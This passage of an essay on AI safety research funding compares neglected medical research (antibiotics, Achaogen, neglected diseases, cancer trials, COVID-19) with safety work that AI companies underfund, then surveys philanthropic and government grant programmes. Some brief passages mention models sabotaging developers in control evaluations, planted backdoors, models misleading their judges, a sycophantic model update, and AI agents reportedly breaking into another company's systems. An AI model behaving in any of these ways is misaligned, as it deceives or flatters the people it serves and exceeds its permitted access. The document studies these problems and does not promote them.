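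Supporters of working inside companies can also point to staff who changed what their employer studied. Christiano and his colleagues got OpenAI to work on human feedback before the company had a product to improve. At Google DeepMind, the interpretability team argued for its own move to more practical problems. An outside critic could have made the same argument but couldn't have reassigned any researchers.

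But the employer can also change what its staff study. In Anthropic's spring 2026 campaign, researchers moved from other work to safeguards and security. That was good for safety, but it also shows how quickly a company can redirect people when it has to. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team couldn't get the computing power it asked for. Someone who joins a company to study failures with no commercial importance may therefore end up studying commercially important ones under the same job title. The change would not appear in pay data or in a count of safety staff.

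A researcher's choice also matters less if someone else would do the job equally well. A company that can't hire one person for post-training can usually raise its offer and find another, but a non-profit looking for someone to work on supervising models that mislead their judges may have few candidates and no room to raise its offer. When a capable person turns down the non-profit for the company, the company may gain only the difference between that person and the next candidate, while the non-profit's project may not happen at all. Who fills a company post can also matter. An interpretability team may have one post with access to an unreleased model, and if the person who takes it only wants to improve the product, nobody outside the company can do the work that person leaves undone.

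## Antibiotics and neglected diseases as precedents

Drug companies have been choosing between profitable and unprofitable research for much longer than AI companies have. They register their clinical trials publicly, and those listed on a stock exchange publish accounts. Economists can therefore see which research the companies neglect and test some of the explanations for that neglect.

### Why a good antibiotic earns little

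Someone with high blood pressure may take the same pill for decades, but most people finish a course of antibiotics within two weeks. Doctors also hold a new antibiotic back until older ones have failed, because bacteria become resistant sooner to widely used drugs. CIDRAP's *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* (2019) notes that drug companies' earnings depend on how much they sell, so this sensible caution leaves the developer with very few sales.

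Hospitals add to the delay. According to Fortune (2019), a new antibiotic may go through three or four rounds of review before a hospital agrees to stock it. Prices for new antibiotics are also low, partly because older drugs usually cost much less. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antibiotic development needs economic incentives* (2021) puts total US sales of branded antibiotics in 2018 at $535 million, and the cost of developing one at $1.3 billion over 10 to 15 years.

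A London School of Economics study, cited by MedCity News, estimated the net present value of a new antibiotic at minus $50 million, compared with $1 billion for a new arthritis drug. Net present value is a project's future income minus its costs, with later amounts counted for less. An investor would turn down a project worth minus $50 million even if nobody had ever developed an arthritis drug, so the comparison doesn't show that arthritis drugs drive out antibiotics. Arthritis drugs would displace antibiotics only if both were worth developing and the company lacked the money or the scientists for both.

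Large, profitable companies used to help small ones develop and sell antibiotics. Small companies took the drugs through the early stages, then found a large partner to pay for the late trials and the sales force. When large companies left the field, as Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) and others told Congress, small ones lost that route to patients.

### What happened to Achaogen

Achaogen, a Californian biotechnology company that first raised money in 2004, developed the antibiotic plazomicin and went bankrupt while selling it. *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin*, by Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth, reconstructs what happened from the company's public filings. Investors provided about $550 million, or 71% of its funding, which implies a total of roughly $775 million. Governments provided 26% and philanthropies 3%.

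The drug, plazomicin, was meant for infections with carbapenem-resistant Enterobacteriaceae (CRE), gut bacteria that survive some of the strongest antibiotics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in June 2018, but only for complicated urinary tract infections in patients with few or no alternatives. Achaogen's trial in patients with serious CRE infections had enrolled too few people, and the FDA refused to approve the drug for that use.

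In 2014 a financial analyst forecast that the antibiotic plazomicin would bring in US revenues of $63 million after approval and sell for the equivalent of $9,750 per five-day course. Achaogen launched the drug at $4,955 a course and sold $0.8 million worth in 2018, or about 160 courses at that price. Plazomicin cost $945 a day, while colistin, an older drug for the same bacteria, cost $56.

Meanwhile the company's costs were at their highest, as it built a sales force and its research spending peaked at $103 million. An executive later put the cost of the studies, monitoring and tests required after approval at $35 million for a single use of the drug. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019) reports a loss of $186 million for 2018. Achaogen's bank then blocked $25 million of the company's cash, and Achaogen dismissed some of the salespeople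 it needed to win over hospitals.

Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Hogan Lovells (2020), the law firm that advised on the sales, reports that the Indian company Cipla bought most of the rights to Achaogen's antibiotic plazomicin outside China for $4.65 million plus possible later payments, and another buyer paid $4.5 million for the Chinese rights. Cipla withdrew its application to sell the drug in Europe in 2020 because meeting the regulator's requirements would cost too much (BioCentury, *Cipla’s withdrawal of antibiotic marketing application latest sign of AMR market failure*, 2020). By then the World Health Organization (WHO) had put plazomicin on its list of essential medicines.

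Some of this was particular to Achaogen, especially the failed trial, but its competitors weren't doing well either. CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* (2019) describes an analysis of plazomicin and two rival drugs by two infectious disease specialists, Cornelius Clancy and Hong Nguyen. Together the three drugs sold about $101 million in a year, with $92.7 million coming from just one of them. Clancy and Nguyen estimated the whole US market for new CRE drugs at $289 million a year, while a new drug company generally aims for about $300 million by itself.

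Holding the new antibiotics in reserve explains only part of their low sales. Clancy, Nguyen and others estimated that American hospitals used them in 35% of the cases where they should have been the first choice, although they worked better than colistin and were less toxic. A course of the best-selling one cost about 20 times as much as colistin. So some patients who needed a new antibiotic didn't get one, and the developers lost those sales.

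### Paying before and paying after

Push and pull funding can both make an unprofitable project worth starting. Suppose a project costs $C$, succeeds with probability $p$ and then earns $R$. If we ignore delays, a company goes ahead when $pR$ is greater than $C$. A push grant of $g$ or a pull reward of $M$ changes the condition to

$$pR > C - g \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(R + M) > C.$$

No company would start a project that costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of earning $400 million, because its expected earnings are only $40 million. A grant of slightly over $60 million would make the project worth starting, and so would a promise of slightly over $600 million if it succeeds. The two cost the funder the same on average.

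With push funding, the funder chooses the projects and pays for the failures. Pull funding leaves the choice and the risk to companies, but the funder has to define success beforehand, and companies have to believe that the funder will still pay many years later. The wait also makes pull funding more expensive. Investors who want a 10% annual return and expect to wait 12 years need about three times as much as they would if they were paid immediately.

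Antibiotics have received considerable push funding. CARB-X, a partnership based at Boston University, has supported more than 100 early-stage projects since 2016 with money from governments and foundations. It awarded Achaogen $2.4 million for another drug, and the company received $1.3 million of that before failing. Fortune's *To avoid the superbug pandemic we must fix the business model* (2021) describes the AMR Action Fund, in which large drug companies and others promised $1 billion to bring two to four antibiotics to market within ten years.

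Government grants helped get the antibiotic plazomicin approved, but hardly anyone bought it, which shows the limits of push funding. Since 2012, the United States has also offered antibiotic developers five extra years without competition, but these add little revenue when a drug hardly sells.

In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying Pfizer and Shionogi a fixed annual fee of up to £10 million each for access to one antibiotic from each company, regardless of how much its doctors prescribed. The scheme expanded to the whole UK in 2024, with a maximum of £20 million a year per drug. These contracts remove the company's reason to push sales of a drug that doctors should use sparingly. They are only weak evidence about whether such payments encourage research, because both of the first drugs were already on the market and Britain buys a small share of the world's medicines.

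The US version, the PASTEUR Act, would be much larger, spending $6 billion on contracts with fixed annual payments. Members of Congress first introduced it in 2020, and it has never received a floor vote, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. They reintroduced it in the House in February 2026 and in the Senate in June. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2026) cites a Center for Global Development estimate that spending $63 billion a year on antibiotic research and access worldwide would bring $1.7 trillion a year in benefits. The estimate depends on many assumptions, but it gives legislators a standard for how much spending is enough. Any comparable estimate for interpretability would have little evidence behind it.

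The results so far are disappointing. The WHO counted 90 antibacterial products in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 in 2023, and considered only 15 of them innovative. There might have been fewer without CARB-X. But after six years without a vote on the PASTEUR Act, companies have also become wary of counting on a future reward.

CIDRAP also reports that Brad Spellberg, an infectious disease doctor in Los Angeles, and his colleagues argue that incentives increased antibiotic development, but that too many of the new drugs cover the same few bacteria. The FDA had approved five new drugs for CRE in four years, yet official priority lists still included it. Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory predicts this kind of overcrowding, although here public money attracted the developers. Spellberg's group proposed an expert panel that would keep revising the list.

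Wells and colleagues worry that a single payment on a drug's approval may not save a small company that then has several expensive years before sales pick up. Jim O'Neill, the economist who led a British government review of drug resistance, suggested in 2019 that a government-owned company could take over such drugs because it wouldn't need to earn a return for investors (BioWorld's *A decade of incentives to promote antibiotic development*).

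### Diseases of people who can't pay

Americans and Europeans who need an antibiotic can usually pay for it, directly or through insurers and taxes, but most people with sleeping sickness can't pay for the drugs they need. In 2002, Trouiller and colleagues found that companies had brought 1,393 new drugs to market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16 of them, about 1%, were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, although these diseases caused more than a tenth of the world's ill health.

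Pedrique and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2013 for the years 2000 to 2011, with a longer list of neglected diseases. Only four of 336 entirely new drugs were for those diseases, again about 1%. Including vaccines and new versions or uses of old drugs raised the share to 37 of 850, or about 4%. More products were reaching patients, but most came from existing compounds. Money was still short when COVID-19 arrived. Nyang’wa, LaHood and colleagues (2021), in *TB research requires strong protections, innovation, and increased funding*, cite a gap of more than $1 billion between what tuberculosis research needed and what it had.

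Three attempts to fill the gap work quite differently.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and several public research institutes founded the non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) in 2003. It raises money from governments and foundations and hires universities and companies to develop treatments. By its twentieth anniversary it had delivered about a dozen. The best known is fexinidazole, the first all-pill treatment for sleeping sickness. An older drug for the disease's late stage contained arsenic and killed about one patient in 20. A German company had dropped fexinidazole in the 1980s, and DNDi rediscovered it and developed it with Sanofi.

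Many of DNDi's other treatments combine or reformulate existing drugs, and the organisation depends on its donors staying interested. Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*, note that people often regard this model as quite successful but that economists have studied it less than pull funding. DNDi also helped start GARDP, a sister organisation for antibiotics, and GARDP's *Activity Report 2018* (2022) describes its progress.

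In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. To get a share, a manufacturer had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Kremer, Levin and Snyder reported in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

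Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that most of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which already had vaccines in late development for rich countries, and that the price was still too high. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, didn't enter until the end of the decade. So the commitment probably did much more to expand production and speed up delivery than to start new research. That may have been worth the money, but it makes the commitment a poor precedent for funding discoveries that haven't been made yet.

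Since 2007, a company that wins US approval for a drug against a neglected disease has received a voucher that shortens the FDA's review of another drug of its choice by about four months. The company can also sell the voucher. Knight Therapeutics sold one to Gilead for $125 million in 2014, after winning approval for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis.

Miltefosine had already been used in India for more than ten years, and public bodies had helped to develop it. Critics concluded that the voucher had rewarded paperwork, and noted that the law didn't require Knight to supply the drug to patients at a reasonable price. The voucher led to little that wouldn't have happened without it.

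Even so, the idea behind the voucher is relevant to crowding in. The voucher's value comes entirely from profitable drugs, because a company will pay more for four extra months of sales when the drug is a likely best-seller. The law therefore uses profitable research to raise the reward for neglected research. Some advocates of antibiotics want to go further and let a developer extend the monopoly on one of its other drugs, in which case patients who need that other drug would pay for the antibiotic.

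### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Counting missing drugs can't show why they are missing. Sleeping sickness has few treatments because its victims are poor, but it might also be difficult to treat. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found a way to separate such explanations for cancer.

A company usually has to show that a cancer drug keeps patients alive longer, so a trial is quick if most patients would otherwise die within a year and very slow if most would live for ten. The paper compares two prostate cancer trials. A private company paid for a three-year trial in patients with advanced disease, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with an early form.

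The patent system makes slow trials especially unattractive. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for it before the trials. In simplified form, a company's value from a drug that takes $L$ years to test, and society's value from the same drug, are proportional to

$$\sum_{t=L}^{19} \delta^t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=L}^{T-1} \delta^t,$$

where $\delta$ is the value today of money or health one year from now, and $T$ is the number of years until a better treatment replaces the drug. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.95 and $T$ is 50. Lengthening the trial from three years to 18 then costs society 59% of the drug's value, because patients have to wait. It costs the company 92%, because only two years of the patent are left. If investors are also more impatient than society, the gap is wider.

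Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients made little difference. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, compared with about 6,000 for patients whose cancer hadn't spread. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

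This pattern alone doesn't show that companies respond to trial length, because better treatments for early cancers might be scientifically harder to develop, or patients might want them less. The paper's first test uses leukaemias and lymphomas. For these blood cancers, the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts survival, such as a return to normal blood counts. Trials can therefore be short even if patients live for many years.

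Trials for blood cancers didn't become rarer as survival improved, which they should have done if science or demand explained the pattern. There were also 112% more trials for blood cancers than for other cancers with the same survival rate. Blood cancers had no significant advantage among the cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, which makes it less likely that they are just easier to study. By comparing blood cancers with other cancers, Budish and colleagues estimated that each additional year of delay reduces research by 7–23%.

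Society also prefers quick results, so companies that respond to delay could still be making the right choice. The second test therefore compares private trials with public ones. When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and the difference for private trials was 4.4 percentage points larger. Sponsors were known for only about half of the trials. Of the trials with known sponsors, about 120 took more than 20 years, and almost all of them were publicly funded. All six drugs that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

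The paper's best-known figure is 890,000 years of life lost among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. Budish and colleagues estimated how much longer patients with other cancers would have lived if their survival had improved as it did for blood cancers. They valued the loss at $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure how badly companies chose, since surrogate endpoints would save lives even if companies had already made the best choices for society.

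Heidi Williams, one of the three, told MIT News that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives. The study is strong evidence of underprovision, but it gives no evidence on whether trials for advanced cancers took scientists or money away from trials for early ones. Companies might have avoided an 18-year trial even if they had no other use for the money.

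A surrogate can also mislead. Prostate cancer patients have a blood marker called PSA, but nobody knew whether a drug that lowered it would help them live longer. If companies only had to show that a drug lowered PSA, they would have a reason to do much more research, but the resulting drugs might not save anyone. Companies also have little incentive to find out which surrogates are reliable, because every competitor can use the answer. The US government paid for that research in heart disease. The Framingham Heart Study followed a large group of people for decades and found that high blood pressure and cholesterol were major risk factors. The FDA later accepted both as surrogates, and companies developed drugs to lower them.

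### Did COVID-19 research displace other trials?

The pandemic was much closer to an experiment on displacement. Demand for COVID-19 research rose enormously in early 2020 for reasons unrelated to other diseases, so a sudden fall in trials for those diseases would suggest crowding out.

Agarwal and Gaule first used a global public registry of clinical trials to measure how research normally responds to market size. They defined market size as deaths from a disease, weighted by the income of the countries where they occur. Across 75 diseases, those with a 1% larger market had 0.43% more trials. Doubling the market would therefore bring only about 35% more trials, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on pull funding alone.

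There were 1,433 COVID-19 trials in 2020, compared with about 150 expected under that rule. With other assumptions about the death toll and the response to market size, the actual number was between four and 26 times the expected number. Nearly half of all trials that started in April were for COVID-19.

To look for displacement, researchers counted new trials for each disease other than COVID-19 in every quarter from 2015 to 2020 and compared the pandemic quarters with that disease's usual level. New trials for these diseases fell by around 10% in the second and third quarters of 2020 but were no longer below normal by the fourth. The total number of trials across all diseases rose by 38% over the year.

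In a later summary, Agarwal and Gaule estimate that non-COVID trials fell by less than 2% in 2020 as a whole. About 3,500 trials had started in 2019, so the fall was at most around 70 trials, or one for every 20 that COVID-19 added. COVID-19 research may not have displaced even those. *COVID-19 Pandemic and Trends in Clinical Trials* describes overwhelmed hospitals that couldn't enrol new participants or see existing ones, which would have stopped some trials even if nobody had studied COVID-19.

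*Impact of COVID-19 on clinical trials and clinical research*, a review of other studies, concludes instead that the pandemic severely impeded funding for unrelated trials. This is partly compatible with the finding that the damage was small, which rests on a count of new trials. That count doesn't show how many existing trials ran out of money or how many new ones were too small to be useful. It also misses laboratory research that would have led to trials years later.

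The result is still surprising if one expects the number of researchers to be fixed. Goolsbee's study of American scientists implied that much of any extra research money goes into higher pay. But in 2020 the amount of research rose by more than a third within months. Public institutions ran 70% of the COVID-19 trials, often with no prospect of profit, and many researchers presumably worked harder because people were dying. Many trials also tested existing drugs, which is much quicker than developing new ones.

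The result may not apply to RLHF, because the study concerns an emergency that mostly attracted public researchers, while the crowding-out claim is about a lasting increase in the profitability of one kind of work inside a few companies. A hospital doctor can run a COVID-19 trial for six months and then return to cancer research, but someone who joins a post-training team may stay there for years. Still, the study shows that even a huge, sudden increase in one kind of research needn't come mainly at the expense of the rest.

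### How far AI safety resembles medicine

| | Antibiotics | Drugs for neglected diseases | AI safety research without a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could buy it | Hospitals and health services | Governments and donors | Unclear for most of it |
| How a buyer knows it works | Clinical trials and a regulator | Clinical trials and a regulator | Benchmarks for known faults, little for hidden ones |
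| What a patent is worth | Little, because sales are low | Little, because patients are poor | Probably little |
| Whether it protects the company that declines to pay | Slightly | Hardly at all | Partly |

Britain could start its antibiotic subscriptions because one health service buys most of the country's hospital drugs, and that service knew what it wanted and could sign a contract. A government could in principle buy evidence that a model has no hidden goals, but it would be buying on behalf of everyone the model might harm, many of them abroad. Funding for neglected diseases is the closer parallel, since donors pay on behalf of people who have no part in the contract.

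Measuring success is a much bigger obstacle. Everyone in the pneumococcal commitment could check whether a vaccine worked, but interpretability researchers don't yet have a test that would establish whether a model is safe when it has a reason to mislead them. Without one, a pull funder can't tie payment to the full result, so it would have to pay for something less or rely on push funding.

The example of blood cancers suggests that better measurements would attract companies. In AI, one candidate is an audit in which researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether a method finds it. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a method could pass the audit and still miss natural faults, just as a drug might lower PSA without saving lives. RLHF has the same problem because it relies on people's approval, and people sometimes approve of bad answers, as the sycophantic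 GPT-4o update showed. A funder who pays for success on a bad measurement could get a lot of research that does little for safety. Establishing which tests predict a model's behaviour in use would help every developer, so it probably needs public money, as the Framingham study did.

Patents matter least of the four. They protect a drug company from imitators, but Achaogen's problem was a lack of customers, and safety research without a product has the same problem. The fixed patent term also discourages drug companies from long projects, which use up more of the term before the drug can be sold. AI research mostly avoids this effect because AI companies sell their models within months of training them. They may still neglect long projects if they expect competitors to overtake them or very powerful AI to arrive first.

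AI companies differ most from drug companies in the last row of the table, and this difference supports the optimists' view. Someone who runs a drug company in New Jersey is unlikely to catch sleeping sickness, and the company loses nothing if a treatment never appears. But an AI company that neglects research on dangerous behaviour can be among the first harmed by that behaviour. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to pause training and later shelved a release.

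Antibiotics are a warning against relying too much on self-interest, though. Surgery and many cancer treatments depend on antibiotics that still work, so companies that sell cancer drugs would lose patients and sales if resistance became common. Many large companies still abandoned antibiotic development. Each would bear only a small part of the loss, and each would benefit from a new antibiotic no matter who developed it. AI companies face a similar problem with dangers that any of them could cause. A company has much more reason to find out whether its own model will embarrass it next month than to pay for a general method that would mainly prevent a rival's model from causing a disaster.

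Achaogen's experience applies more directly. Most of its public funding went toward getting the drug approved, and nobody had arranged to fund what came afterwards. A grant for a new way to detect deception could have a similar outcome if no company has a reason to run the detector on every new model, keep it working as models change, and delay a release when it finds deception.

The medical studies suggest a way to test for displacement that nobody has applied to AI. Budish and colleagues could separate the effect of delay from that of scientific difficulty because blood cancers had a shortcut that other cancers lacked. Agarwal and Gaule could look for displacement because they had quarterly counts for 75 diseases before and after a shock. A similar test for RLHF would need quarterly figures, starting before 2022, for the staff and computing power each company devotes to each kind of safety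 research. The companies have those figures, and a regulator could ask for them.

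## What universities, philanthropies and governments can fund

Governments and charities paid for much of the medical research that drug companies neglected. They could also fund the AI safety research that AI companies neglect, and universities could do much of it. But all three lack the AI companies' newest models, enormous numbers of chips, and records of how customers use the products.

### Who is good at what

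A tenured professor can spend years on a question that no customer cares about. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities should take on questions that are too speculative or too slow for shareholders. They also describe universities that judge research by counting papers and citations. Academics judged this way have much the same reason as company teams to choose work with a benchmark and a quick result.

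Universities are short of money too. In 2021 the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI of all kinds, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. Individual grants can be far smaller. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes one of $412,500 over two years for work on making AI agents safer. Assuming a rough price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole grant would buy about 206,000 chip-hours. The example of agent research used above, with 150 two-day experiments on 64 chips, would need more than twice that.

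Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities can't compete at the frontier and should concentrate on judging whether research is sound. In AI safety, that could mean finding out which tests predict how a model behaves in use. But academics can't do this properly on models they aren't allowed to examine.

Philanthropies can move fast and accept a high chance of failure. The largest in this field is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few funders are this large, so a researcher whose approach doesn't appeal to Coefficient's staff has few other places to ask for $10 million. The organisation has begun to attract more donors.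 Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than its main backer, Good Ventures, but the same staff advise on where much of that money goes.

Governments can raise more money than any foundation, and only they can compel a company to do anything, but they are usually slower. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, on 30 July 2025 and gave them until 10 September to apply, according to AISI's *How to apply*. The UK government announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the launch, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI had hundreds of proposals to compare, though, while Coefficient was considering one.

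### What the main programmes chose

In its 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough (Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*). Its guide for applicants lists 21 research areas and marks its favourites (Open Philanthropy, 2025). The guide also marks areas with a high bar, which it encourages applicants to avoid if they have a choice.

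Four of the starred areas concern how badly a model might behave:

- finding inputs, preferably innocent ones, that lead a model to pursue a goal its developer has forbidden
- control evaluations, in which one team makes a model try to sabotage its developers and another team tries to get useful work out of it safely
- stress tests on models with deliberately planted faults, like those in *Sleeper Agents*
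- alternatives to adversarial training, such as searching a model's internal activity for states that cause bad behaviour, which avoids having to find the prompts that produce them

Unlearning was on the list but had no star. Delaney and colleagues found few or no company papers on control, planted faults or unlearning.

For the first area, Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which a model skilfully pursues a harmful goal. It ruled out hallucinations and honest mistakes because it expected those to disappear as developers made their models more capable. A funder worried about crowding out has to make many such judgements about what companies will do without help.

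The Alignment Project funded a wider range of subjects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the project's 60 grants, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is designing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Another grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study how an AI adapts to its users and what it should be built to forget.

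Few companies would have paid for either. But My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists "methods for post-training and elicitation" among the areas in which AISI invited proposals, and companies already spend heavily on post-training. A third project, at Stanford, aims to make training results more predictable. Its researchers will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which any AI company would like to know.

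In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said applications for another round of funding would open in the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A laboratory that had hired people in the hope of a second grant might have struggled to keep them.

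ARIA, the British research agency, had planned to pay one team £18 million to develop the machine-learning part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme (DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025)). It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had wanted a special team to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway.

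ARIA is supposed to fund work that probably won't happen without it, according to the programme's new director (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). By that standard, the cancellation was right if the forecast was right. The money can go to tools for proving mathematically that software does what its designers intended. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with such a proof, and ARIA expects early applications in cybersecurity and microelectronics (*Safeguarded AI*). These applications have more obvious customers than a general method for making AI safe. Even a public agency with no product to sell has therefore moved towards nearer-term uses, much as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did, and partly for the same reason, that powerful AI may arrive soon.

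Companies also publish lists of work they would like outsiders to do. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says that Anthropic lacks the capacity to invest in many of its suggestions. Three of the suggestions would help with failures that customers don't pay to have fixed: detecting when a model is behaving strangely without knowing in advance what to look for, finding out whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, and training a model well when the feedback it receives contains systematic errors it could exploit.

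Funders should still treat the list with some caution. Anthropic chose topics that developers would find useful, so the list is a poor guide to theory that no developer wants yet. It can also go out of date. For example, it included monitoring a model's internal activity, which Anthropic later did itself with the low-compute probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A foundation that had paid for the same probe would have added little.

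### How much outside money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The table gives a rough total for 2026. The plans of Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), two smaller philanthropic funders, come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. SFF gave about $29 million to AI work in 2025, or 86% of its $34 million total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Alignment Project's £27 million is converted at $1.35 to the pound.

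| Funder | Commitments expected in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion |
| Macroscopic | $100 million |
| Alignment Project | $36 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million |
| Total | About $1.2 billion |

The total leaves out many smaller donors, most government programmes and university spending from their own budgets. It also includes £5.6 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, which isn't strictly outside money. Adding up what grantees receive wouldn't give a better total, because they often share funders. For instance, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both contributed to the funding announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

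A bigger problem is that commitments can cover several years. Coefficient's staff recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Together these come to about $58 million a year, or 42% of their total. If all of Coefficient's 2026 grants were spread like these two, about $420 million would cover the first 12 months, and much of the money approved in August will pay for work in 2027. Once payments from older grants and other funders are included, outside organisations may spend between $500 million and $750 million in 2026.

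Only part of that pays for research without a product. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants as technical alignment and oversight, or 7% of the $168 million. The share must be much higher in 2026, because Redwood's grant and a $160 million grant to Resolution alone total $230 million. Resolution is a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language.

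Company spending is harder to estimate. The staff counts above range from 373 people at four companies to 873 if they include many post-training staff. If each person costs between $500,000 and $1 million a year, the total is between $190 million and $870 million, excluding computing power, which could easily double it. Renting one per cent of OpenAI's computing power would cost about $300 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, and nobody outside the company knows whether safety research gets more or less than that.

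So outsiders and companies may spend similar amounts on safety, which would have been hard to believe in 2024. Even so, outsiders may not be able to do similar work. Renting all of OpenAI's chips at the same price would cost about $30 billion a year, and the company can reassign some of them to safety whenever it wants.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that new donors could eventually spend $37–100 billion a year across all causes. If one per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million to $1 billion a year. But Coefficient Giving says it is already limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

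### What a grant adds

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a project on which a company would have spent $6 million anyway, and the company withdraws. The project grows by only $4 million. If $G$ is the grant and $D$ is the money it displaces, its additionality is

$$\frac{G-D}{G} = \frac{10-6}{10} = 40\%.$$

Another project might have attracted only $1 million without the grant, so the same $10 million would add $9 million. The foundation should prefer this second project unless each added dollar does more than 2.25 times as much good in the first. A funder who ranks projects only by quality will often overlook this difference, because companies also like good projects.

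How the company uses its $6 million also matters. If it spends the money on looking for hidden goals, the foundation has indirectly paid for that research, but if it spends the money on sales, the foundation has subsidised a product. If a quarter of the extra $4 million only raises the pay of people who would have done the same work, $3 million is left for additional work. Goolsbee's study of scientists' pay makes this a concern for Coefficient, which encourages the organisations it supports to offer higher salaries.

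The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, tries to address displacement by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to claim this, and few can know what companies are secretly planning. A funder could instead ask companies directly, or wait to see whether they take up a subject, though waiting is risky if the danger is close.

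Economists have also studied whether research subsidies in general crowd out private spending. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 35 years of evidence. About a third of the studies found that public money replaced private money, but the review criticized many studies for not making clear what they were comparing. *The Effectiveness of R&D Subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) combined 52 later studies of individual companies. It rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private spending, but found no sign that they substantially increase it.

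On that evidence, the $6 million in the example is pessimistic for an average subsidy. The figure may be realistic for work companies already want, such as better graders or cheaper safeguards, but far too high for the mathematics of agency.

### Four ways that support can do harm

Displacement wastes money, but a grant for alignment research can also make AI more dangerous. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations on how to avoid both outcomes. It recommends funding the projects that reduce large risks the most relative to how much they increase AI's usefulness, since companies already have strong reasons to make AI useful. It doesn't rule out projects that do both. A funder with a small budget can support only the projects with the best ratio, but one with a large budget will run out of them and have to accept others. Coefficient's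 budget has grown about sixfold in two years, so it may be reaching that point.

The first danger is that the research speeds up capabilities more than it improves safeguards. A more useful model brings in more money for training the next one and can help with the research. Applicants may also describe capability research as safety research to get a grant, which is easiest when a large programme has a vague purpose. Interpretability research could also speed up capabilities. Guest and colleagues cite a paper on processing longer texts that credits interpretability with making the work possible, but they doubt that such accidental contributions matter much, because so many people are trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

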